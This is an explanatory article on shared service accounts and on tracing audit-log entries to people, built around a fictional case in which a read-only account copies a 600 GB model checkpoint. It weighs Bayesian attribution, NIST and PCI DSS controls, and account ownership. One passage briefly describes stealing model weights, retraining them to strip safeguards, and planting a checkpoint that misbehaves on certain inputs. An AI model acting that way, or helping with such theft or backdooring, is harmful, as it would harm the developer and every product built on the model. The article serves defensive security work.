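# Shared service accounts and the problem of tracing logged actions to a person

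## Accounts, credentials and audit logs

A service account is a computer account for a program to use. Organisations create service accounts so that programs can read files, start other programs and change settings while nobody is at a keyboard. People can often use these accounts too, and any account that more than one person can use is a shared account. Computer systems log what each account does, and a log entry usually contains the account's name. Someone reading the log can see that an account copied or deleted a file, but may be unable to tell which person, if any, caused this.

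### The basic terms

An account is a system's record of someone or something that may use it, such as a bank clerk's login on the bank's computers. A credential is whatever proves an identity to a system, such as the clerk's password, a key (a long secret number, usually in a file), a certificate or a token (a string of characters that a system issues after a successful login, usually for a limited time). The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from NIST, the United States standards institute, defines a credential more narrowly as the record that binds an identity to a password or key, and calls the password or key itself an "authenticator". Under both definitions, the system can check the secret but not who is presenting it, so the bank's computers treat anyone who types the clerk's name and password as the clerk.

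A workload is a running program, such as the payroll run at the end of the month or the job that trains an AI model. A machine identity is any identity that a system gives to a workload or device rather than to a person, such as the certificate inside an office printer. Service accounts are the most common form. A payroll program might log in to the staff database as payroll-batch, a name that belongs to no employee. Kubernetes is open-source software that many companies use to run programs across large groups of machines. Its documentation page *Service Accounts* distinguishes accounts by intended use, with service accounts for workloads and automation and user accounts for people. On Google Cloud, which rents out computers and storage, a service account has an email address like an employee's, but it has no password and nobody can sign in with it through a browser.

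A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation, such as reading a stored file. A role is a named bundle of permissions. Google Cloud administrators grant roles on particular resources and cannot grant permissions individually. For example, the Storage Object Viewer role on a bucket (a container for files) lets its holder read the files in that bucket.

A service account holds roles on other resources but, unlike an employee's account, is also a resource on which people can hold roles. An engineer with the right role on a service account can act as that account.

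An audit log is a chronological record of system activities, according to NIST's *audit log* entry. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says the purpose is to answer "who did what, where, and when?" A hospital's audit log, for example, may list which login opened which patient's file and when. These logs identify "who" by account. If only one person uses an account, its name identifies them nearly as well as their own name would.

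### Why programs have accounts of their own

A training job can run for weeks and may need to reopen its files at any hour, with nobody present to type a password. The engineer who started the job could run it under her own login, but then it would have every permission she has, including access to her email. It would also fail if she left the company and the company suspended her account. The audit log would record her name against every file the program used, even while she was asleep. A separate account for the program keeps its actions apart from hers in the log. But when people share that account, their actions appear in the log under the program's name.

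Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* gives a more practical reason. New user accounts often depend on a corporate database and a formal approval process, whereas an engineer can create a service account for one task on demand and give it only the permissions which that task requires. Cheap creation also means large numbers. Okta's *What are non-human identities?* puts the ratio of such identities to human ones at up to 50 to 1 in some environments, though Okta sells software for managing them and offers no source for the figure. (Okta's terms differ slightly: it applies "non-human identity" to the whole family and keeps "machine identity" for servers, containers and devices.)

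### How several people come to use one service account

Most of the reasons people use a service account are innocent. An engineer whose training job cannot open a file will want to try the same read under the job's account, because a test under her own account would not check the job's permissions. Google Cloud lists this kind of testing among the uses of impersonation, which means obtaining credentials that let one identity act as another. It also lists giving a user temporary extra access and locally developing applications that can only run as a service account.

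The technical routes are more varied than the reasons. Google Cloud describes several in its guidance on securing these accounts:

- An administrator can grant an engineer a role on the service account that lets her request short-lived tokens for it.
- Anyone who has a copy of the account's key file can use it, without logging in as anybody else first. Such files are easy to copy and easy to forget.
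- Many engineers can open a shell (a command line that runs whatever they type) on the machine where the workload runs. The platform supplies tokens for the service account to programs on that machine, and by default even a program with the lowest privileges can request one.
- An engineer who can edit an automated pipeline can add a step to it. The new step runs under the pipeline's service account, even if she has no permission to act as that account herself.
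- Someone with the power to change the account's access policy can add herself, or a colleague, to the list of people who may use it.

Broad grants give more people access to a service account. Google Cloud groups resources into projects, and a role on a project applies to everything inside it. An engineer who holds the Service Account Token Creator role on a project can therefore impersonate every service account in that project. The general-purpose Editor role includes the permission to create service account keys. A dozen or more people on a team can easily end up with access to one account without anyone having decided that so many should have it.

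Counting the people with access also takes some work. According to Google Cloud, the full list for a resource comes from combining the resource's own policy with those of the project, folders and organisation above it. Even that list can omit someone who kept an old copy of a key or who can log in to one of the machines by other means.

### A checkpoint copied at 03:10

The following case is fictional, although each step in it relies on ordinary features of cloud platforms.

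A company trains AI models on rented cloud machines. Its training pipeline, a chain of programs that prepare data, train the model and test it, regularly saves a checkpoint, which is one or more files that record the model's state at that moment. The checkpoints are kept in a storage bucket, and later stages of the pipeline read them to resume after a crash or to run tests. The company created a service account named ckpt-reader for this purpose, with a role that gives it read-only access to the bucket. Sixteen engineers can use ckpt-reader, some through a role on the account, some through a shell on the training machines, and some through a key file from an earlier project.

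At 03:10 one night, the service account ckpt-reader copies a 600 GB checkpoint to a destination that nobody on the team recognises. The audit log contains the time, the file and the operation, but the only name in it is the account's.

The account's read-only role did not prevent the copy. Copying requires permission to read at the source and write at the destination, and whoever controls the destination can grant the write permission. There was also little time to intervene, because 600 GB takes eight minutes to transfer over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

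The most important part of a checkpoint is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. At two bytes per weight, 600 GB can hold 300 billion weights, or fewer if the file also holds the working data that the pipeline needs to resume training. Someone who steals the weights gets the product of the whole training effort and needs only suitable computers to run the model. The thief can also train it further to remove its safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copy. Someone who could write to the bucket might replace the file with a version that behaves normally except on certain inputs, and every product built from that file would inherit the change. The ckpt-reader account is read-only, so this would require another account, such as the one that saves the checkpoints, which some of the same engineers may also be able to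 use.

### The attribution gap

Attribution means tying a logged action to the person who caused it, with a stated degree of confidence. Questioning someone requires less confidence than dismissing them. The attribution gap occurs when the log identifies an account but not the person who used it.

The 03:10 entry correctly records that the ckpt-reader account copied the file. The account had permission to read the checkpoint, so the access check worked as the company had configured it. However, investigators have no link from the account to a person, and the entry does not contain one.

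Google Cloud warns in its documentation that if a service account authenticates with a key, "there is no reliable way to tell who used the key". An entry of this type in its *Example logs for service accounts* contains the account's address and the key's identifier but no person's name. Other ways of using a service account can record the person's name in the log, depending on the service and its settings. Google Cloud's audit logs also contain the name of the service account but not of the application that used it. If the company had let a second pipeline share ckpt-reader, the entry for the copy would not show which pipeline had made it.

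A company can have this gap and still satisfy a rule about what its logs must contain. CSF Tools' *03.03.02*, a republished NIST requirement, calls for audit records with the identity of the "individuals, subjects, objects, or entities" associated with an event. On a literal reading, the 03:10 entry meets this requirement, because ckpt-reader is an entity. The version it replaced required organisations to ensure that they could trace individual users' actions uniquely to those users, and the entry would not meet that requirement if an engineer made the copy.

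The gap hurts innocent people as well as investigators. Non-repudiation is the security term for protection against a person's false denial of an action. The company does not have this protection for ckpt-reader. If one of the sixteen engineers made the copy, that engineer can deny it, and the other fifteen cannot use the log to prove that their own denials are true.

### Three explanations of the same entry

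The pipeline may have made the copy. Someone may have changed a configuration file on Tuesday so that checkpoints also go to a new test cluster, and the job may simply have reached that step at 03:10. If so, the team can treat this as ordinary engineering work. They find the change, confirm that the company controls the destination, and either correct the setting or tell everyone about it, without revoking anyone's access.

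An engineer may instead have made it by hand, using the pipeline's credentials. She might have had a good reason, such as an experiment due the next morning, or she might work in an office where 03:10 is the middle of the afternoon. She might also be taking the model to a competitor. If the explanation is innocent, a conversation settles the matter. Otherwise, the company has to involve lawyers and personnel staff, preserve evidence it can rely on in a dispute, and remove her access. Replacing ckpt-reader's key would do little by itself, because an engineer with permission to act as the account can request a new token a minute later. The company must also correctly identify the engineer before it accuses anyone.

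The remaining possibility is an intruder with a stolen credential. Google Cloud's access tokens are bearer tokens, so they work for whoever holds them, and a leaked key file works the same way. Speed matters most in this case, because the intruder may steal another checkpoint while the company is questioning sixteen engineers about their movements. The company needs to cut off the credential, find out how it leaked, and search the preceding weeks for anything else the intruder did, while assuming that the intruder has other ways in.

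The person on call has to act before knowing which of these is true. Delay does the most harm if the entry came from an intrusion, but responding as if it did also does damage. If she disables ckpt-reader, every running job that depends on it loses access to its checkpoints. Deleting the account is worse, because a new account with the same name does not receive the old one's permissions, and Google Cloud advises against deleting a service account that running machines still use. If the cause was a configuration change, the company has idled an expensive cluster because of a changed setting. If the cause was a dishonest engineer, the sudden shutdown has warned that engineer, who can still erase the evidence on her laptop.

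More than one of these explanations can be true at once. The pipeline may have made the copy because an engineer added a step to it, or because an intruder planted code in a repository from which the pipeline downloads. Google Cloud describes this second danger for machines with privileged service accounts. An intruder may also have started from an engineer's laptop and used that engineer's permissions while the engineer was asleep. Tracing the request to one of the pipeline's own machines would therefore not be enough. Google Cloud advises that investigators must also find out which user or application caused the service account to act, and the 03:10 entry contains neither.

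## What it takes to attribute an action to a person

Suppose each engineer in the fictional 03:10 case had used a personal account. The log entry for the copy would then contain alice instead of ckpt-reader, but the investigators would still have to show that Alice was using the account.

### Attribution and its neighbours

Attribution means tying a logged action to a person. People usually do it after the action, working from the log and any other evidence they can find. The system makes its own checks before it carries out the action. In identification, a request arrives with a claimed identity, such as ckpt-reader. In authentication, the system tests that claim by checking a credential. In authorization, it decides whether that identity may perform the operation. Software completes these steps in a fraction of a second, and at 03:10 it completed them all correctly. People can still attribute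 an action to the wrong person when every automatic check was right.

Accountability means that a person has to answer for an action or a resource. A manager may be accountable for a copy she neither made nor knew about, while the engineer who made it does not have to answer for it because nobody can attribute it to him.

Non-repudiation, the protection against false denials, requires the strongest evidence. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards that United States agencies and many companies use, covers it in control AU-10. The control requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for that individual, performed certain actions, which each organisation selects. NIST's examples include signing a contract and approving a purchase, and it suggests digital signatures as one technique. Creating a digital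 signature requires a secret key, so a valid signature shows that somebody used the key, but not who. This makes "irrefutable" a hard standard to meet. A less strict, optional addition to AU-10 has organisations decide how strongly to bind information to the identity of its producer, depending on how sensitive the information is.

### From Alice's account to Alice

We can infer from Alice's name in the log that she took the action only if the company issued the credential to her, nobody else had it, nobody took over her session, and the log is intact.

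The first premise is the easiest to check, because most companies keep a record of the accounts they create, but it can still be false. An administrator who sets Alice's first password knows it until she changes it. The company may also have reused the account name alice for a new employee after an earlier Alice left, so a reader of old entries could blame the wrong one. NIST tells organisations to verify the identity of whoever receives a new credential and to block reuse of account names for a period.

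Establishing that nobody else held the credential is harder. Alice's password still works after a thief copies it, so she may not notice the theft. She may also have told a colleague her password, typed it into a fake login page, or used it on another site that later leaked it. Multi-factor authentication makes theft harder by requiring two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a physical device. An optional NIST control puts one of the factors on a separate device, because an intruder may find credentials stored on a compromised computer. Alice could still lend both factors to a colleague.

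Someone can also take over a session, the period after login in which the system accepts requests without asking for the password again. They can do this with Alice's unlocked laptop or with a copy of the token that the system issued to her browser when she logged in. Her second factor does not prevent this because she has already presented it. One defence in the NIST catalogue is to confirm the action through another channel, for example by contacting the user's mobile phone before carrying out a request. A company could do this for copying a checkpoint, but it would be impractical for every file that an engineer opens.

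NIST warns that people with privileged access may be able to stop the auditing of their own actions or alter the log. *Obtaining and Admitting Electronic Evidence* (Krotoski, Passwaters and colleagues, 2011), a bulletin for United States federal prosecutors, describes successful manipulation as highly improbable. A connection passes through firewalls, proxies and servers, many of which keep their own records, and a forger would have to change all of those records consistently. An analyst can test a doubtful entry by comparing it with the other records.

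That argument holds for traffic that crosses several organisations' equipment, but inside one company a single administrator may control most of the logs. The comparison also requires the other records to exist, and Krotoski and colleagues found that many providers had kept theirs for only a few days. Even when all the logs match, they show only that a request came from a certain address at a certain time. The user identity field is empty in the bulletin's example of a web server log.

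If each of the four premises has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that all of them are true is at least 92%, whether or not the failures are related. But the error rate for ordinary logins is a poor guide to the error rate for suspicious ones. If a thief controls one in 10,000 of the sessions under Alice's account, and is 1,000 times as likely as Alice to copy a checkpoint to a strange destination in any given session, the thief would make about 9% of such copies. If the thief were 10,000 times as likely, the share would be about half.

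A personal account is not enough to attribute an action to its owner, because someone else may have used it. With a shared account, investigators can use other evidence to identify the user. NIST suggests comparing logs with records of physical access, which may show that a person was in the building at the time. In the UBS PaineWebber sabotage case, prosecutors tied actions under a shared administrator account to one man. Still, a personal account gives investigators a much better starting point, because they can begin with its owner and anyone who might have obtained the owner's credential.

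### Measuring the strength of an attribution

The candidate set is everyone who, on the evidence so far, could have performed the logged action. Let N be the number of people in it, and suppose that all of them are equally likely at the outset. The investigators then find evidence that is L times as probable if Alice made the copy as it is if any particular other candidate did. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that Alice made the copy:

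**L / (L + N − 1)**

Alice's probability is her share of the total weight, where she has a weight of L and each of the other N − 1 candidates has a weight of 1.

For example, the investigators may find that Alice's laptop was connected to the company network at 03:10. Suppose there is a 90% chance of this if she made the copy, and a 3% chance if someone else did, because she is occasionally online at that hour anyway. L is 90 divided by 3, or 30. Sixteen engineers can use ckpt-reader, so the probability that Alice made the copy is 30/45, or about 0.67. If only two engineers could use it, the same evidence would give 30/31, or about 0.97.

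The investigators also need to check the other fifteen laptops, because a company that looks only at the person it already suspects will miss evidence that fits someone else equally well. If Ben's laptop was connected too, and the same percentages apply to him, the evidence fits both engineers equally well and Alice's probability falls to 30/(30 + 30 + 14), or about 0.41.

Further evidence can raise L. If a second finding fits Alice ten times better than the others and is independent of the first, multiplying the two values gives an L of 300, and with sixteen candidates her probability rises to about 0.95. It is easy to mistake related findings for independent ones. "Her laptop was connected" and "her laptop was switched on" are nearly the same fact, so multiplying their values would count it twice.

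The formula assumes that exactly one person in the candidate set made the copy, that everyone in the set was equally likely to begin with, and that the evidence fits everyone except Alice equally badly. Real cases rarely meet all of these conditions. An engineer who uses ckpt-reader every day is more likely to have made the copy than one who last used it a year ago, and the pipeline may have made the copy without anyone directing it that night.

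A possible theft makes N especially hard to state. Sixteen engineers have access to ckpt-reader, but anyone in the world could have a copy of its key. Nobody can count these people, and most are very unlikely suspects. It is more practical to add "an intruder" as one more candidate, weighted by how likely a theft was. If an intruder was initially as likely as the other fifteen engineers together, and the laptop evidence fits an intruder no better than it fits them, Alice's probability falls from 0.67 to 30/60, or 0.5.

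An intruder who worked through Alice's own laptop is a worse problem, because the connection record fits that intruder just as well as it fits her. If this kind of intruder was initially only as likely as any one engineer, Alice and the intruder each have a probability of 30/75, or 0.4. The investigators can then be 80% confident that the copy came through her laptop without knowing whether she was using it.

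The number of people with access to a shared account can overstate how many could have taken a logged action. Someone on a flight without internet access at 03:10 could not have typed a command at that time, and an engineer whose access the company fully revoked in March could not have used the account in June. Ruling such people out is often easier than finding evidence against one of the remaining candidates.

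### Cases in which "who did it" is unclear

Two engineers may work at one keyboard, with Alice logged in and typing the command that Ben tells her to run. All four premises are true, but the log contains nothing about Ben. The formula does not help because it treats the candidates as mutually exclusive, so raising Ben's probability lowers Alice's. Both caused the copy, and a fair attribution would name both and describe what each did. If Alice believed she was running a routine test, Ben may deserve most of the blame even though he never touched the machine. NIST's catalogue includes an optional control called dual authorization, which requires two authorised people to approve certain commands. The system can then record both names, but only for commands the company has chosen in advance.

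In another case, an engineer writes a script that copies checkpoints to a backup site every month, and then resigns. The script keeps running under ckpt-reader. One night it copies a checkpoint to the old backup address, which now belongs to another company. The former engineer caused the copy by writing the instruction, but she may have had permission to write it, and the destination was safe at the time. Attributing the copy to her is accurate, but accusing her of wrongdoing would be misleading. The failure was one of accountability, because nobody took over the script or stopped it. If she had written the script to send out a checkpoint after she left, the log entry could be identical and the accusation would be fair. The investigators therefore need to know when she wrote each line and what she knew then, and the 03:10 entry records neither.

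Attribution can also fail when a colleague edits a scheduled job. Alice set up a job that runs every night under her personal account. On Tuesday Ben, who has permission to edit the job, adds a line that copies the checkpoint to his own storage. The job runs at 03:10, and the log entry contains Alice's name. All four premises hold, since the company issued the credential to her, Ben never saw it, nobody took over a session, and the log is intact. Yet Ben made the copy. It is better to add a fifth premise, that Alice chose what her account did, than to keep the four and count anyone who can edit the job as a holder of her credential. Under that count, very few credentials in a large company would have a single holder. To test the fifth premise, the investigators need the job's change history, and they have to attribute the edit as well. If Ben made the edit under a shared account, they still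 have to find out who was using that account.

### How much confidence is enough

The confidence required depends on what the company or a court intends to do. Opening an inquiry requires very little. Before there is any evidence, each of the sixteen engineers has a 1/16 probability, or about 6%, of having taken the action. That is enough to ask all of them whether they were working that night, because the question does little harm to those who are innocent.

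Suspending someone's access requires more, but not necessarily attribution. NIST has a control for disabling the accounts of high-risk individuals, which covers people who, on reliable evidence, intend to do harm and people through whom an adversary will do harm. Alice could fall into the second group without having done anything wrong, and her employer could give her that as the reason for the suspension.

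In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone without proving misconduct. In Britain, an employment tribunal asks whether the employer honestly believed the employee was guilty, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. Civil courts in both countries generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. A probability of 0.67 would pass that test, but a company that dismissed people whenever it reached that level would be wrong in about a third of cases.

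A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts generally decline to put a number on this. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read literally as a ratio, this gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 0.91. The evidence needed to reach a given probability depends heavily on the number of candidates:

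| Probability for one candidate | L needed when N = 2 | L needed when N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 15 |
| 0.67 | 2 | 30 |
| 0.91 | 10 | 150 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1,485 |

With two candidates, the laptop evidence gives a 0.97 probability that the suspect made the copy, which appears to be enough to convict. But if there is a 10% chance that an intruder made it, the probability falls to about 0.87, so a prosecutor would have to address that possibility first.

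Getting a log admitted as evidence is much easier than convicting someone with it. According to Krotoski and colleagues, doubts about a record's trustworthiness normally affect how much weight the jury gives it, not whether the court admits it. They cite *United States v. Safavian*, a 2006 decision in which the judge refused to exclude emails merely because someone could have altered them. The defendant could still raise that possibility with the jury.

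### What the rules demand

Three controls in the fifth revision of the NIST catalogue, published in 2020, directly concern shared accounts. NIST's August 2025 update did not change their requirements.

AC-2(9) allows an organisation to use shared accounts only if they meet conditions it sets itself. NIST asks the organisation to consider the increased risk from the lack of accountability, but the company in the 03:10 case could write a condition such as "needed for testing the pipeline" and continue as before. A separate part of the catalogue requires the company to change a shared credential whenever someone leaves the group that uses it, and the key file from an earlier project suggests that the company did not.

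IA-2(5) is more demanding because it requires people who share accounts or credentials to each prove their identity before gaining access. If two of the sixteen engineers had done so on the night of the copy, and there was no other way into the account, the only candidates would be those two and anyone who had stolen their credentials. The control does not require each later action to be recorded under the name of the person who logged in, so two simultaneous users could still be indistinguishable in the log.

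AU-10, the non-repudiation control, applies only to the actions that an organisation selects. FedRAMP, the United States programme that approves cloud services for government use, sets a minimum list. Cloudaware's *AU-10 Non-repudiation (H)* reproduces a version that covers adding, modifying, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data. Copying a checkpoint to an outside destination plausibly counts as sending data. Reading a checkpoint is not on the list, although an engineer who displays the file or loads it into a program's memory may be partway to taking it.

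Many organisations never have to meet the stricter controls. NIST groups its controls into baselines, default sets for systems where a failure would do low, moderate or high damage. STIGViewer's *Individual Authentication with Group Authentication* lists IA-2(5) for the high baseline only, and STIGViewer's *Non-repudiation* does the same for AU-10. An organisation that follows only NIST's moderate baseline can therefore let people use a shared account without first checking who each of them is. FedRAMP sets its own baselines, and Cloudaware's *AC-2(9) Account Management* lists the control on shared accounts in both the moderate and high baselines.

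PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard for organisations that handle card data, is stricter. Under requirement 8.2.1 of version 4.0.1, as reproduced in WithPCI's *8.2.1 All users are assigned a unique ID*, every user must have a unique ID before accessing the relevant systems or card data. The aim is to make all actions by all users attributable to an individual. Assessors interview the responsible staff and examine audit logs to check this. The requirement exempts accounts on shop terminals that can access only one card number at a time.

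Requirement 8.2.2 permits shared credentials only as an exception. According to WithPCI's *8.2.2 Group, shared, or generic IDs, or other shared authentication credentials*, the organisation must meet all of these conditions:

- It prevents use of the shared ID except in exceptional circumstances.
- It limits the use to the time that those circumstances require.
- It documents a business justification.
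- Management explicitly approves the use.
- It confirms the identity of the individual user before granting access.
- Every action is attributable to an individual user.

The ckpt-reader account would fail on several counts if it held card data, since engineers use it routinely and nobody can attribute their actions. (A further requirement, 8.6.1, covers people who log in with accounts meant for systems and applications.) PCI SSC, the council that maintains the standard, confirms in *Does PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.2 allow users to share authentication credentials?* that the rule applies to all shared credentials, not only those of administrators. To confirm who is using an account in an emergency, it suggests password vaults, which store shared credentials and control who can take them out.

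PCI SSC describes the intent as making every action attributable to "an individual user ID", whereas the objective of 8.2.1 refers to an individual. The four premises are needed to get from the user ID to the individual. AWS's *r8.2 Unique identity and federated user lifecycle*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business on meeting the standard, similarly offers log events "attributable to unique identities" as evidence. A company can pass such an assessment with a log of unique names and still accuse the wrong person after a theft.

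### The objection that this is surveillance

A log that ties every action to a named employee also records when she starts work, how long she pauses and which files she opens. An employer that collected it to investigate theft could use it to judge her productivity, or to find out who has been reading the company's policy on union membership. Staff have good reason to object. NIST also warns that monitoring accounts for unusual use may reveal previously unknown information about people's behaviour, and that names in audit records could enable "the tracking and profiling of individuals" and may not be needed for operations.

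A company can attribute actions without anyone watching engineers' names every day, as long as it can find the right name after an incident. A log can contain a pseudonym for each engineer, with the table that links pseudonyms to people stored elsewhere. For logs that pass between organisations, NIST describes cryptographic techniques that separate individuals from the audit information while preserving accountability. Shared accounts also protect privacy poorly. If someone uses the shared account ckpt-reader to copy a checkpoint and the log contains no person's name, the company may search the laptops of sixteen people and question them all about their night, though at least fifteen of them had nothing to do with it.

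This reply works for recording a name beside each access to a checkpoint, but it is much less convincing for recording everything an engineer types, which NIST treats separately as session audit. NIST advises organisations to activate such recording only in well-defined situations, for example when they suspect a specific individual, and to consult lawyers and privacy officials. Pseudonyms offer little protection if an engineer's own manager holds the table that links them to names. The company would do better to give the table to someone outside the engineering team and log each time anyone opens it.

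## The accountable owner of a machine identity

The accountable owner of a machine identity is the named person who answers for its existence, permissions and use. In the fictional 03:10 case, suppose the company keeps a register of its service accounts, and the entry for ckpt-reader names Carol, the head of training infrastructure. Carol must be able to explain why the account exists, why it can read checkpoints and why sixteen engineers can use it. (Some companies appoint a similar person, called a sponsor, for each AI agent.)

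### Owner, creator, operator and user

Dan created ckpt-reader two years ago and has since moved to another department. The creation record still names him, but he no longer knows who uses the account and has no authority to remove anyone from it. *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that cloud logs often list a pipeline or a temporary login as the creator instead of a person. The researchers, who work for the security vendor Sola Security, never count a service account as an owner. They trace the pipeline's run back to the code change or work ticket behind it and treat the people named there as possible owners.

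The team that runs the workload restarts the pipeline when it crashes and probably knows its behavior better than Carol does. But a platform team may run hundreds of workloads for other departments without any say in what those workloads' accounts can read.

The goal of attribution is to identify the person who performed a given action. That person could be any of the sixteen engineers or an intruder, and Carol may not be among the candidates.

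Even a perfect register would not show who made the copy. If Carol had confirmed the entry for ckpt-reader the day before the copy, and every word of it was correct, the entry would still be the same whether Alice, Ben or an intruder made the copy. The register therefore has an L of 1 for every candidate and leaves each engineer's probability unchanged.

### What an owner can do

The person on call can phone Carol at 03:20 and ask whether anyone expected the copy. If Carol knows that her group added a test cluster on Tuesday, the two of them can check the destination against that change and, if it matches, leave the account enabled. If she has never heard of the destination, a harmless configuration change is less likely and the case for disabling the account is stronger. She can also list the jobs that would stop if the account were disabled. Her answer still needs checking, because a colleague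 may have made a change without telling her, or she may have been involved in the copy.

Much of an owner's work comes before any incident. Carol approves each person who asks to use the account, and later reviews the list of users. If a review had cut the list from sixteen engineers to six, the laptop evidence, with its L of 30, would give a probability of 30/35, or about 0.86, that it was Alice, instead of 0.67. Carol also has the credentials changed when a user leaves, and retires the account when the pipeline no longer needs it.

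### The life of an account

NIST's account-management control, AC-2, requires an organisation to assign account managers and specify each account's authorised users and permissions, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 AC-2*. The copy on ATO Pathways adds that designated staff must approve requests to create accounts. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) includes an inventory of service accounts in its widely used list of safeguards. The inventory must record at least a department owner, a purpose and a review date for each account, so a company can meet this safeguard without naming a person. CIS also leaves the safeguard out of its starting set for small organisations. A stricter company could have its software refuse to create an account until a current employee has accepted ownership. If a pipeline creates the account, the name has to come from whoever requested it.

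**Periodic confirmation.** The owner confirms that the workload still needs the account and that each person on the list still needs access. CIS requires reviews of service accounts at least quarterly. A version of AC-2 for agencies that handle United States criminal justice data, which myctrl.tools reproduces, requires account reviews only once a year, so an engineer who changed jobs just after a review could keep her access for almost twelve months if nobody acted sooner. CIS also has assessors compare the inventory with the accounts that exist. This comparison can find accounts that nobody registered, which owners would miss when reviewing their own entries.

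Removing a departing engineer from the list of a shared account's users does not disable a key file she has already copied, so NIST has organisations change shared credentials when someone leaves the group. The *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026), a survey whose sponsors had no part in its design or analysis, found that only 8% of organisations replaced more than three-quarters of their machine credentials every 90 days. The inspector general of the United States Department of Homeland Security found that the immigration agency USCIS did not adequately manage its service accounts (DHS OIG, 2022). HSToday reported that 653 of these accounts had passwords more than a year old, including 338 with passwords unchanged for over five years.

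Ownership can change often. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes Facebook's system for recommending owners of files, databases and other software assets. The paper reports roughly 10,000 changes of owner in four months among about 100,000 scheduled data pipelines, partly because the company was making a special effort to correct its records. The system suggests an owner, and people accept or reject the suggestion. Acceptance is important for service accounts too, since a new owner who has not agreed to the job may not know she has it. The old owner should tell the new one who uses the account, where copies of its key exist, and which jobs depend on it.

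AC-2 requires organisations to align account management with their procedures for staff who leave or transfer. The criminal justice version gives one day to notify account managers of such a change. If Carol is the one leaving, that notice must go to someone else, such as her manager, who answers for ckpt-reader until a successor accepts it. The company should also replace any key Carol could have copied. It should not automatically disable everything she owned, because the training jobs will still be running after she leaves.

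CIS tells organisations to delete or disable accounts after 45 days of inactivity, where their systems support this. Activity is a poor test of whether an account is needed, because a forgotten nightly script can keep an account active for years, while one used only for year-end accounting may look dormant for eleven months. An owner can tell these cases apart. It is safer to disable the account first and delete it only after every scheduled job has had a chance to fail. The company should keep the register entry, because an investigator may read the account's old log entries long after its deletion.

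### How accounts lose their owners

Some accounts never had an owner. An engineer can create one for a short test and forget it, and software can create thousands without anyone recording an owner for them. In the organisation that Gilat and colleagues studied, nobody used the standard owner and team labels on cloud resources.

Other accounts lose their owner when she resigns, a reorganisation splits her team or the project ends. The register may still contain her name, so a search for blank owner fields will miss these accounts. The company has to compare the register with its list of current staff, and even that will not catch an owner who moved to another department and stopped looking after the account.

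A company can try to recover owners from its other records. Gilat and colleagues had AI agents search tickets, code history, staff directories and audit logs for people connected to 100 cloud resources, and the agents found at least one verified person for 99 of them. Together, these agents and a general-purpose agent used for comparison found 230 verified links between a person and a resource. Only 49 of these links were to someone named on the resource or recorded as its creator, while 141 were to people who built, changed, ran or answered for it. This is encouraging, but the study covered one organisation, an AI model checked the evidence, and the sample included many kinds of resource besides service accounts. Someone who once fixed a pipeline has not necessarily agreed to answer for its service account, so the company still has to ask that person and give them the necessary authority.

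### A person, a team or a job title

If a machine identity's owner is a named person, others can phone, question and replace her, but she will sometimes be on holiday and may leave the organisation. A team outlasts any one member, but each member may assume that another has reviewed the list, and a reorganisation can abolish the team.

If a service account's owner is recorded as a job title, such as "head of training infrastructure", ownership passes automatically to whoever is appointed next. However, the account has no accountable owner while the post is vacant, and a new holder may not know that forty service accounts came with the job. If the register links the title to the staff directory, it can show the current holder's name and flag a vacancy.

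Facebook used several kinds of owner. Ahlgren and colleagues considered two particularly important in practice: individuals and on-call rotations, in which engineers take turns responding to problems. They also let the owner depend on the purpose, such as reviewing code or responding to an incident. For ckpt-reader, the best arrangement is probably Carol as accountable owner, a named deputy, and an on-call rotation to respond at 03:10. An engineer on the rotation can disable the account but may not know why it has access to the checkpoints.

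### How common ownerless accounts are

Vendors' figures vary too widely to give a useful estimate of the share of service accounts without an owner. Veza, which sells identity software, reported in 2026 that 8% of identities in its data were orphaned, a common term for accounts without a current owner or user. Orchid Security, another vendor, put the share of orphaned accounts at 40%. Neither figure measures the share of service accounts without an owner, because Veza's data mix people's accounts with machine identities and Orchid counts accounts that remain available after their users have gone.

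Vendor surveys of opinion have a different limitation, which is that they group unclear ownership with other problems. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 51% of organisations named unclear ownership and excessive permissions as their main pain points, according to SecurityBrief. The sponsor, Oasis Security, sells software for managing machine identities. The 51% is a count of worried organisations, and it doesn't separate the two problems. A 2026 survey by the security vendor Sophos, which ASIS International summarised, put weak management of machine identities at 40.6% among the causes of breaches, but orphaned service accounts were only one example within that category.

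Public auditors don't sell software, but the two recent audits cited here measured related failures rather than the number of accounts without an owner. In Australia, the Queensland Audit Office's *Information systems 2025* (2025) attributed 8.5% of the weaknesses it found in state bodies' IT controls to the security of non-human system accounts. It described these accounts as having weak passwords and more access than they needed.

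The inspector general's audit of CBP, the United States border agency, found a more extreme case. FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities* reports that all of the agency's more than 76,000 network users had access to one highly privileged service account. Any of them could have changed passwords and permissions. CBP blamed human error and difficulty in tracking changes to access over time, among other causes, and has since revoked the excessive privileges. According to ExecutiveGov, the agency could not identify all of its privileged accounts or verify that the required periodic reviews had taken place. If all 76,000 users were equally likely to have taken an action, investigators would need evidence with an L of about 76,000 to raise the probability that a particular user was responsible to one half.

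### Should the owner answer for unattributed use?

A company could make Carol answer for everything done through ckpt-reader that nobody can attribute to someone else. The main argument for this rule is that it gives her a reason to fix the account's problems before an incident. Sharing an account saves engineers time every day, while the harm is rare and falls on investigators and innocent colleagues. Carol is well placed to reduce that harm by shortening the list of people with access, replacing old keys and requiring a login method that records names. The rule also ensures that somebody has to explain an action that sixteen people deny.

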